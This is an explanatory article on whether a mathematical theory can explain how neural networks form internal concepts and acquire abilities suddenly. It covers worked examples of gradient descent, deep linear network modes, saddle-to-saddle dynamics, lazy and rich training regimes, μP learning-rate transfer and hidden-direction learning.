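# Can there be a mathematical theory of how neural networks form concepts and gain abilities suddenly?

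## What a theory of learned concepts and sudden abilities would have to explain

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the function, and a training procedure sets the numbers using examples, such as labelled pictures or, for the language models behind chatbots, huge amounts of text. Trained networks have two properties that researchers cannot yet explain. Their internal activity contains patterns that match recognisable concepts, such as the edge of an object or the direct object of a verb, although no programmer put those concepts there. Some of their abilities also appear suddenly, either at one point during training or between one network size and the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote to inform policymakers, lists both among the technical obstacles to managing AI's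 risks: new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably", and the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood".

### How a network learns

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that the computing units of a neural network are still called neurons only for historical reasons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its own set of numbers, called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as turning a negative total into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as its inputs. These outputs, called activations, change with every input to the network, whereas the weights change only in training. The network's representation of an input is the whole pattern of activations it produces for that input.

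Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, and a way to lower it. The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input $x$, one hidden neuron with activation $h = w_1x$, and an output $w_2h$. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 4, and the weights start at $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1$. The hidden activation and the output are then both 1, so the output is 3 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, it is 4.5.

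The gradient is the list of slopes that give how fast the loss changes as each weight rises. Here the slope is −3 for $w_2$ (the error times $h$) and −6 for $w_1$ (the error times $w_2x$), so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope by a small multiple, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w_2$ rises to 1.3 and $w_1$ to 1.1. The output becomes 2.86 and the loss falls to about 0.65. Training consists of repeating this step, and the same formula covers a network of any size:

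$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss.

The loss in this example depends only on the output, but the step also moved the hidden activation from 1 to 2.2, so the representation changed as a by-product. Any pair of weights whose product is 2 gives the right answer, so the data do not determine the final value of $h$, which could be almost anything. The starting weights and the update rule determine which value it reaches.

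Language models use a design called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through the layers, and every layer adds two corrections to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

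$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head uses the content of the text to compute how much to take from every earlier token. The feed-forward part works only on the current position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this division in similar equations. Both parts add their outputs to a running sum, a vector that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns this vector into a probability for every possible next token.

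The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, as given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin, a model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44 and "that" at 0.08. The loss on the next token is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.5 if it continues with "that". The formula has no term for grammar, arithmetic or authors' names, so whatever a model learns about these, it learns because doing so lowers the average loss.

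### A process with nothing hidden

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a training run into four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the task expressed by the loss, and the learning rule with its starting weights. The people who run the training know all four and can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. Meteorologists and neuroscientists can't observe their systems this completely. Simon and colleagues conclude that deep learning is hard to explain because it is complex, not because its workings are hidden.

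The two-weight network already has a little of this complexity, since the slope for $w_1$ contains $w_2$ and the slope for $w_2$ contains $w_1$, so neither weight moves independently. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion trainable numbers coupled in this way, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens of text whose structure nobody has managed to characterise simply. Anyone with enough computers can run such training and see what it produces, but that is an experiment. A theory would have to derive the result, or the important part of it, with less work than running the training.

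### What needs explaining

The most basic thing we can't yet explain is which concepts a network forms. In a network that processes images, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces. Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers have found attention heads in language models that connect a direct object to its verb, and others that connect a phrase to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. A property of the input that a network encodes internally is usually called a feature, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Text contains countless regularities, and a theory should let us predict from a body of text which of them a network will develop a feature or circuit for.

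A network represents concepts as arrangements of numbers, so a concept inside it also has a geometric form. Words with related meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together. For example, "sweet" is nearer to "honey" and "candy" than to "fried". Much research on the insides of networks also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the feature is strongly present when the activation vector extends far in that direction. Simon and colleagues list this as a working assumption that still lacks a derivation and an account of when it should fail.

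A theory would also have to explain why some abilities grow gradually while others show an abrupt transition, a large change in performance or internal structure within a small range of training time or model size. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public copies of the weights from successive points in training, and measured how much better the models predict a random sequence of tokens the second time it appears. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training, the advantage was a negligible 0.022 in log-probability. At the next public copy, after about 2.1 billion tokens, it was 9.7, which means the models gave the right token a probability roughly 16,000 times higher on the second appearance than on the first. Training had about doubled between the two copies, so the jump may have been much faster than they can show.

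A theory would have to account for model size as well as training time. An emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares Pythia models of several sizes, with ten versions of each that differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. On a simple repetition task, some small models succeeded while others of the same size never did during training. The time at which models succeeded varied with the seed, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. A theory of when an ability appears therefore has to take the seed into account or predict a range of times instead of a single one. The finding also makes it harder to define a size threshold for an ability,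 since a small model that fails at the end of its training may have succeeded with more training.

### Description, regularity and derivation

Researchers can know a good deal about a trained network without having such a theory. For example, they can examine the network, find an attention head that links objects to verbs, and show what it does. Simon and colleagues compare this work, known as mechanistic interpretability, to biology, and regard it as still largely qualitative. But describing a head after training, however accurately, doesn't explain why training produced that head and not another.

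An empirical regularity is a pattern that holds across many networks and that people can use for prediction without knowing its cause. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were regularities of this kind before Newton, and scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, are now. Howe's main experiment found a regularity that predicts when a network will gain an ability. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language with identical settings and different seeds. All of them learned to continue a repeated sequence, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, an attention head that focuses on the previous token formed first, a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. The order in which the runs formed this head almost exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). Howe then fixed a rule,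 that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the head, and applied it to new networks with a different width and sparser repetition. The rule was right 10 times out of 10 on these networks and 9 times out of 10 on a new artificial language.

This is real prediction, but nobody had derived the number 975 from the data or the architecture, and it was not a constant. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap grew by a factor of 2.27. A better rule used a proportion instead. Across 80 runs, the warning sign came at a median of 84 percent of the time to the ability, though nobody has derived that figure either. The warning sign can also appear in networks that cannot acquire the ability. In a language that Howe designed so that attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the head formed in all ten such networks, and the original rule raised a false alarm every time.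 Howe had expected this from an understanding of what the head is for. A stricter rule that also required early signs of the behaviour itself gave no false alarms.

A derivation starts from the ingredients and works forward to the outcome. In the two-weight network, if the steps are very small, gradient descent changes $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ at the same rate, so the difference between them keeps its starting value of 0.75. Training stops when the product of the weights is 2. Only one pair of positive weights meets both conditions, about 1.29 and 1.55, so the hidden activation for the input 2 must settle near 2.58. This is a prediction about a representation that does not appear explicitly in the loss, and it can be made before training and checked afterwards.

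Results of this kind rest on assumptions (here, tiny steps and no nonlinear operation) that are easy to forget once the result is established. For this reason, Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, labels theorems, proof sketches, empirical laws and open research programmes separately. It also records what each theory controls, under which assumptions, and which phenomena the theory leaves out. One of its examples is a theorem that explains why training succeeds in very wide networks but may explain nothing about how features form.

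Four questions bring out how far a proposed explanation gets.

1. Does it start from the data, the architecture and the training rule? Many accounts start halfway, for instance by assuming that features are directions, and work out the consequences. Simon and colleagues accept such assumptions as temporary tools, provided that someone eventually explains them from first principles.

2. Did it predict anything in advance? A good fit to old results is weak evidence. In another set of experiments Howe had an indicator that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. With the rule fixed beforehand and new networks to test it on, the indicator raised alarms for networks that never gained the ability, and Howe dropped it.

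3. How large were the networks in the test? Howe's forecasts for individual runs come from transformers with one or two layers. Even the largest Pythia model in that study, at 410 million parameters, is about a thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

4. Does it define the concept or the ability? A capability is success at a specified task, and the specification can matter a great deal. The Pythia study with ten seeds counts an ability as present if the model's most likely next token is the correct one at the end of training. This criterion is all-or-nothing, so it can date an ability but cannot show how abruptly the underlying probabilities moved. Howe at first dated an ability from the point where a run reached half of its own best score, until a single stray measurement late in one run made nonsense of the date. Concepts are in a worse state than abilities, because "feature" has no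 agreed formal definition, and two theories that both predict the features of a network may not be predicting the same thing.

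## Deep linear networks, where stepwise learning can be derived exactly

A deep linear network has several layers of weights and no nonlinear operation between them. The two-weight network above is the smallest example. With two layers, the output is $W_2W_1x$, where $x$ is the list of inputs and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices (tables) of weights. Multiplying the two matrices gives a single matrix, so depth adds nothing to what such a network can compute. The output is linear in the input, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and adding two inputs gives the sum of their separate outputs.

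Training is nonlinear because each layer's slopes contain the other layer's weights, as in the two-weight example. If all the weights start close to zero, the slopes are also close to zero, and the weights grow slowly until those in each layer are large enough to speed up growth in the other. A network with a single layer has no such feedback. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations exactly under conditions that let each part of a task train separately.

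### Splitting a task into modes

Suppose a network has one input neuron for a canary and one for a salmon, and must output which of six properties each animal has. Both animals move, grow, breathe and eat. Only the canary flies, and only the salmon swims. With a column for each animal and a row for each property, in that order, the training data form this table:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\\1&1\\1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

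The singular value decomposition rewrites any table of numbers as a sum of simpler tables:

$$\Sigma = s_1u_1v_1^\top + s_2u_2v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $v$ is a pattern over the inputs, and each $u$ is a pattern over the outputs. All the patterns have length 1, the $v$ patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u$ patterns. The singular value $s$ measures how strongly an input pattern is associated with its output pattern in the data. A matched pair of patterns, together with its singular value, is called a mode.

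The table above has two modes. The first, with a singular value of 3, captures what the two animals have in common. It treats them alike, and its output pattern is large for the four shared properties and small for flying and swimming. The second, with a singular value of 1, captures the difference between them. It gives the canary and the salmon opposite signs, and its output pattern is positive for flying, negative for swimming and zero for the shared properties. Each mode contributes 0.5 to the canary's entry for flying, which adds up to 1. For the salmon's entry for flying, the contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0.

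These modes train independently of each other under two assumptions. First, the inputs must be uncorrelated and equally strong, as they are here with one neuron per animal. Second, the starting weights must give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to the others. The interference between modes is then zero at the start and stays zero throughout training. From any other start, the modes interfere because their hidden directions overlap.

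### The equation for a single mode

A mode on its own is the two-weight network again. One number, $p$, carries the input pattern into the hidden layer, and another, $q$, carries it on to the output pattern. The strength of the mode in the network is $a = pq$, and training has to bring it to $s$. If the loss is $\tfrac12(s-pq)^2$ and the steps are very small, gradient descent becomes

$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt} = q(s-pq), \qquad \tau\frac{dq}{dt} = p(s-pq)$$

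where $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. By the product rule, $a$ changes according to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = (p^2+q^2)(s-a)$$

The difference between $p^2$ and $q^2$ never changes, as in the earlier example. If $p$ and $q$ start equal they remain equal, both squares equal $a$, and the equation reduces to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

The factor $a$ makes growth slow while the mode is weak, and the factor $s-a$ brings it to a halt when the mode is complete. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts from $a_0$:

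$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\dfrac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Setting $a$ to $s/2$ gives the time at which the mode is half learned:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

In the canary and salmon example, if $\tau = 1$ and both modes start at a strength of 0.001, the shared mode is half learned at time 1.33 and the difference mode at time 3.45.

| Time | Shared mode (final strength 3) | Difference mode (final strength 1) | Total squared error |
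|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 9.88 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 7.98 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

The error hardly changes at first, drops steeply between times 1 and 1.5, slows down at a value near 0.9 and then drops again, although the equations contain no threshold or jump. The second plateau is short here, but its length depends on the starting strength. With a starting strength of one millionth, the half-way times increase to 2.49 and 6.91, while each rise takes as long as before. The period when the first mode is more than 90 percent complete and the second less than 10 percent grows from about 0.65 to nearly 3 units of time. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the rises become arbitrarily short relative to the plateaus.

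A single-layer network trained on the same table has no plateaus. Each of its modes follows $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$ if it starts from zero, so both are half learned at $t \approx 0.69\tau$. The steps therefore come from depth, even though depth does not change what the network can compute.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The solution also gives each item's position in the hidden layer. Each mode has a direction there, and an item's position along it is $\sqrt{a}$ times the item's entry in the pattern $v$. At time 2 the canary and the salmon are therefore still close together, and they move apart as the second mode grows. The data determine these distances, but how each direction is spread over individual neurons depends on the starting weights. The theory therefore predicts the geometry of a representation but not what each neuron does.

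Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used this to explain why children learn broad categories before narrow ones. They generated data by passing properties down a branching tree, like an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of a change on every branch. They calculated that the input patterns of the data's modes follow the branches of the tree, and that broader distinctions have larger singular values. A deep linear network must therefore separate plants from animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual species last. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network had produced the same sequence, but its data set was made by hand, and it was unclear which properties of the data mattered.

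The same equations predict errors that appear during training and then go away. In the canary and salmon example, the network's value for "a salmon flies" climbs from almost zero to about 0.47 at time 2, because by then the network has learned what the two animals share but hardly anything about how they differ. The value then falls back to zero. Gradient descent lowers the total error as fast as it can, which can temporarily raise the error on one fact. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who say that worms have bones, something nobody has taught them. They also prove that a single-layer network never makes such errors.

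Their most direct answer to the question of which concepts a network will form is a threshold. Take $N_o$ items with $N_f$ possible properties, and hide in them a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties. Inside the category a property is present with probability $p$, and elsewhere with the lower probability $q$. Whether the network finds the category depends only on

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

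If $C$ is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a $C$ of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a $C$ of 0.71, and the network cannot distinguish it from the noise. This predicts from data which concepts the network will learn, but only for categories that do not overlap and only under the model's own definition of "concept".

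### When a concept keeps the same direction

A network may represent the same concept along different directions in different contexts. Suppose it processes red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives one direction for shape, and doing the same for the blue objects gives another. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) call the cosine of the angle between these directions the abstraction of the shape concept, which is 1 when they point the same way. A linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activations, can learn shape from red objects and still work on blue ones only if the two directions roughly agree.

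Earlier theory had shown that abstraction is perfect at the lowest possible loss. But when Yang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on pictures of simple solid shapes, abstraction went up and down before levelling off well below 1. To derive such a trajectory exactly, they studied a two-layer linear network under two assumptions. First, the output weights are always optimal for the current representation, as if the output layer learned much faster than the layer before it. Second, the data keep the same structure if squares are swapped with circles, or red with blue.

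The symmetry again splits training into modes that can be solved one at a time. Two of them determine the abstraction of shape. One separates squares from circles. The other separates red squares and blue circles from the remaining two classes, and it can only lower the score. Let $\nu$ be the strength of this second mode divided by that of the first, measured as $\nu_x$ in the inputs and $\nu_y$ in the targets. After unlimited training, abstraction settles at

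$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

With $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, this is 0.82, which corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees. If either ratio is zero, abstraction is perfect, which matches the earlier result for ordinary classification labels. For a language model, $\nu_y$ can be nonzero because the next token is a sample from many possible ones.

The starting weights affect how abstraction changes during training but not its final value. When the shape mode dominates the data and abstraction starts below its final value, abstraction overshoots that value, and smaller starting weights give a higher peak. With very small starting weights, it comes close to 1 and stays there for a time that grows with the logarithm of one over the starting scale. Someone who stopped training during that period would conclude that perfect abstraction was permanent.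 In deeper linear networks, abstraction rises from layer to layer if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and its final value also rises as layers are added.

For nonlinear networks, the exact results cover only two layers of infinite width. With the error function, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity, the endpoint stays close to the linear formula. With ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero, the endpoint depends much more on the inputs, and noiseless targets no longer guarantee perfect abstraction. Yang and colleagues also prove that applying either nonlinearity to a layer's totals never strengthens abstraction.

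Small residual networks, a type of image network, matched the direction of the linear predictions. Over 20 seeds, peak abstraction fell as the starting weights grew, and final abstraction rose with depth. Removing the nonlinearity from a single block tested the weakening effect in two large open models. In the image model DINOv3, this improved or preserved the abstraction of shape in every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, it improved abstraction for all 18 bilingual concepts tested, such as the shift from English to Spanish. Probes did as well or better on 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point. Both tests support the claim about nonlinearities, but because they used finished models, they provide no evidence that concept directions in a language model follow the predicted path during training.

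### What survives outside the linear case

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should solve models of this type first and turn to nonlinearities only when the simpler models fail. They reason that the feedback between layers remains when nonlinear operations are added back. As evidence they cite neural collapse, in which an image classifier's last-layer representations gather into one cluster per class. A linear network started from small weights does something similar, because training strengthens only as many directions as there are classes.

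Their example of a sudden ability uses a set of artificial logic tasks, some much more common in the data than others. A layered linear model, fitted to the first task, reproduced the times at which a two-layer ReLU network learned the rest. However, the linear model's inputs were functions that already computed the answer to each task. The model therefore predicts when the network will learn a skill but assumes that the skill exists as a unit, which a theory of concepts also has to explain. Nam and colleagues accept that some phenomena may need nonlinearities, but think nobody has yet found where the linear models stop being useful.

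A linear network cannot compute whether two inputs differ when each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Neither input alone gives any information about the answer, so every correlation between input and output is zero. The singular values are therefore all zero, and there are no modes for the theory to describe. A small ReLU network can solve this task. The examples above don't show this limit because they use a separate input neuron for every item, which lets a linear network fit any table of properties.

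The special starting weights are a milder restriction. Saxe and colleagues compared their 2013 formula with simulations on a five-level tree of 32 items with 1,000 properties each. Linear networks that started with small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, though somewhat late because their modes competed. A network with an S-shaped nonlinearity also followed the curves reasonably well. Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem, and that the solutions should lose accuracy once training pushes the neurons out of their nearly linear range. In their 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues still found no unified framework for fully nonlinear networks.

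The most general result so far concerns the plateaus, which occur near saddle points, settings of the weights at which every slope is zero although the loss could still fall in some direction. Setting all weights to zero gives one saddle point, and a deep linear network that has learned only its strongest mode is at another. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove that such points exist in fully connected, convolutional and attention networks, because any point with zero slopes in a narrow network is also one in a wider network. They also prove that paths exist along which a wide network behaves exactly like a narrower one. Training from small weights can then move from saddle to saddle, adding an effective unit each time. The unit is a mode in a linear network, a kink in the function of a ReLU network,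 and a head in an attention network. A network trained this way learns simple functions first, where "simple" means needing few units.

The saddles provably exist in all these networks, but the argument that training moves between them is partly heuristic and covers only a few two-layer models in detail. By the same argument, the steps have different causes in different networks. In linear networks, the modes are learned at different times because the data's singular values differ, and modes with equal values are learned together. In simplified attention networks, the modes are separated by differences between the heads' starting weights, which is one way the random seed could influence when an ability appears. Large starting weights can remove the plateaus and may leave the representations almost unchanged by training.

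Proofs for deep nonlinear networks cover only the first saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that a single mode dominates the deeper layers in the best direction of escape. In layer $\ell$, the largest singular value of the weights is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, which is a factor of two in the sixteenth layer. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives the length of the first plateau for smooth nonlinearities. If two layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at normal size, the length grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, as in the linear formula. If three layers start small, it grows like $1/\varepsilon$, so making their weights ten times smaller makes the plateau about ten times longer. In both cases, the length is inversely proportional to the strength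 of the correlation between input and target, the counterpart of $s$. The result requires that correlation to be above zero, so it doesn't apply to the task with two signs.

The pattern of one step per feature does not carry over as easily. Rawal and DeWeese trained networks with a single output on a target made of several nonlinear features, and the networks began to learn all the features together, in fixed proportions, as they left the first saddle. The linear theory would not have predicted separate steps here either, since a single output gives a table with one row, which has only one mode. Still, the result means that one jump in the loss can include several features, so the number of jumps is a poor measure of how many features a network has learned.

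The order of learning also depends on the training rule. Muon is an optimizer, a method for turning gradients into weight changes, and has been used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. It adjusts each update so that all its modes are about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version in a deep linear network. All modes then grow at the same speed, and each finishes in a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. This reverses the order for the canary and the salmon. The network finishes learning the difference between them first, and takes about 1.7 times as long to learn what they share.

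Dragutinović and colleagues also found that the change of order can alter what a network finally represents. They trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats through a shared middle layer, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. With ordinary gradient descent, the network learned a common code that also worked for the pairings left out of training. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings just as well but failed on most of the others. A two-layer transformer showed a similar contrast with the full version of Muon. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives a preference for simple features from the trade-off between the length of a rule's description and how well the rule predicts the data, without reference to the path of training. In this account the move to complex features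 comes with more data, so it could persist under an optimizer that skips the saddles.

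## Very wide networks, and when internal representations change at all

A network can learn a task while its representations barely change from those produced by its random starting weights. Such a network has no learned concepts to explain, so a theory of concepts must first explain when representations change. The clearest answers come from studying networks of infinite width, meaning infinitely many neurons in each layer. Simon and colleagues justify this approach by comparing it to the ideal gas law, which is derived for infinitely many molecules but still describes a real flask of gas. At infinite width, a theorist can describe the distribution of the whole population of neurons instead of tracking each one.

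### How the output scale decides whether neurons move

Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and a fixed multiplier $c$ on its output:

$$f(x) = c\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

Here $w_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $a_i$ is its output weight and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear operation. Before training, the $n$ terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has size about $\sqrt n$. Choosing $c = 1/\sqrt n$ therefore gives an output of size about 1.

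Training coordinates the neurons' changes, so they add up instead of cancelling. If every term changes by $\delta$, the output changes by $cn\delta$, which is $\sqrt n\,\delta$ when $c = 1/\sqrt n$. To move the output by 1, each term has to change by only 0.01 in a network with 10,000 neurons, and by 0.001 in one with a million. With $c = 1/n$, the output changes by just $\delta$, so each term has to change by 1 however wide the network is. Researchers call training lazy when the representations barely move and rich when they change substantially.

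In the lazy case, a straight-line approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$ describes the network throughout training. Its behaviour then depends on a single function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

A kernel is a measure of similarity between inputs. This one measures how far a small training step on $x'$ moves the output for $x$. With squared error and very small steps, the output obeys

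$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer for training example $x_i$. Because $K$ never changes, the equation is linear, and the error splits into patterns that each shrink exponentially at a constant rate. No pattern waits on a plateau and then drops. In the two-weight network from the beginning, by contrast, the kernel is $(w_1^2+w_2^2)xx'$, and for the input 2 it grows from 5 to about 16.3 during training.

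The fixed kernel makes lazy networks the best understood nonlinear networks. Theorists can work out from the architecture which functions such a network learns easily, and can predict its average error on new data. But Simon and colleagues point out that these predictions often overestimate how much data a real network needs. They also note that researchers disagree about how to define feature learning but agree that it at least requires the hidden activations for a given input to change during training. These activations don't change in the infinitely wide lazy network. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues for stating this claim more narrowly, since one well-known comparison behind it concerned a linear network with one hidden layer.

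A small experiment, first done by Chizat and colleagues in 2019 and repeated by Simon and colleagues, shows that laziness does not require enormous width. They trained a network of 200 ReLU neurons to imitate a target made of three ReLU neurons, using two-dimensional inputs so that the weight vectors could be plotted. The network's output was multiplied by $\alpha/200$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight vectors grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons, which a researcher could later identify as learned features. With $\alpha = 30$, the loss still fell, but the weight vectors hardly moved and the network contained no identifiable learned features.

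Intermediate scalings are also possible. In *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, Karkada (2024) requires that the output change at a rate independent of width and that every layer contribute to the improvement. These conditions leave one free choice, a number $r$ between 0 and ½. In a network of width $n$, the hidden representation has length about $\sqrt n$, and a training step changes it by about $n^r$. At a width of 10,000, the representation has length about 100, and the change is about 1 for $r=0$, 10 for $r=\tfrac14$ and 100 for $r=\tfrac12$. Networks of finite width pass gradually from lazy to rich as $r$ rises, but at infinite width every value below ½ is lazy.

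### Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a practical recipe for the rich end of this scale. It sets each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that training changes the activations by the same amount at any width. They called it the maximal update parameterization, or μP. When the width doubles under Adam, a common optimizer, μP halves the hidden layers' learning rate, keeps the input layer's learning rate the same, and divides the variance of the output layer's starting weights by four.

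If wide and narrow networks train alike under μP, the best learning rate for one should also suit the other. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this on image classifiers between 256 and 8,192 neurons wide. The best learning rate shifted about tenfold under the usual scaling but stayed the same under μP. Settings tuned on a language model with 40 million parameters also worked on one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the large model's main training run. Developers of many open language models have since used variants of μP, according to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025).

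The μP recipe may work for reasons other than those the infinite-width theory gives, so this may not be evidence that the theory describes language models. The recipe's derivation assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs better than the random starting weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. Kosson and colleagues measured this factor in LLaMA-style models and found that it soon fell to about one at every width. For most of training, weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, kept the changes in representation equal across widths. The researchers conclude that μP mainly acts like a warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start of training.

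Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) give a different explanation in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They trained transformers with all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from the usual scaling. One of these changes, a higher learning rate for the embedding layer (which turns tokens into vectors), gave nearly the whole benefit. They also point out that the theory assumes few training steps relative to width, whereas real training runs have many. The two explanations have not yet been reconciled, but under either one, the recipe's success is weak evidence for the theory that produced it.

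### Finding a hidden direction

Knowing that representations move does not tell us where they go. To study this, theorists use targets whose answer depends on only a few directions in a large input space. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, write such a target as

$$f(x) = g(Lx)$$

where $x$ has $d$ coordinates, $L$ is a matrix with only $r$ rows, and $g$ is any function of the $r$ resulting numbers. This is a multi-index model. With a single row $u$ it becomes a single-index model, $g(u\cdot x)$. Learning the feature then has an exact meaning, which is finding $u$.

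In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) calculated how long this takes for a single neuron that already has the right $g$ and is trained on a new random example at every step. Let $m$ be the overlap between its weight vector and $u$, both of length 1, so $m=1$ means success. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so $m$ starts near $1/\sqrt d$. While $m$ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to $m^{k-1}$. The whole number $k$, called the information exponent, depends on $g$ and on the distribution of the inputs.

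When the coordinates are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers, the function $g(z) = z^3$ has $k=1$, because $z^3$ is correlated with $z$ itself and a linear trend already points towards $u$. Subtracting $3z$ removes exactly this correlation. The function $z^3-3z$ has no correlation with $z^2$ either, so its exponent is 3. Without the noise from individual examples, the overlap for this target follows

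$$\frac{dm}{ds} = m^2(1-m^2)$$

where $s$ is rescaled training time, and the remaining error is proportional to $1-m^3$. If $d$ is 10,000, the overlap starts near 0.01.

| Rescaled time | Overlap with the hidden direction | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 90 | 0.10 | 99.9% |
| 98.5 | 0.50 | 87.5% |
| 100.4 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 101.6 | 0.99 | 3% |

The error falls by only 0.1% in the first 90 units of time, then almost vanishes within the next 12. The neuron improves throughout, even while the error barely changes. With a million coordinates, the plateau lasts ten times as many units, but the final drop in error takes no longer. Each unit corresponds to a number of steps proportional to $d$, so the plateau measured in steps grows as $d^{3/2}$ if the step size stays the same.

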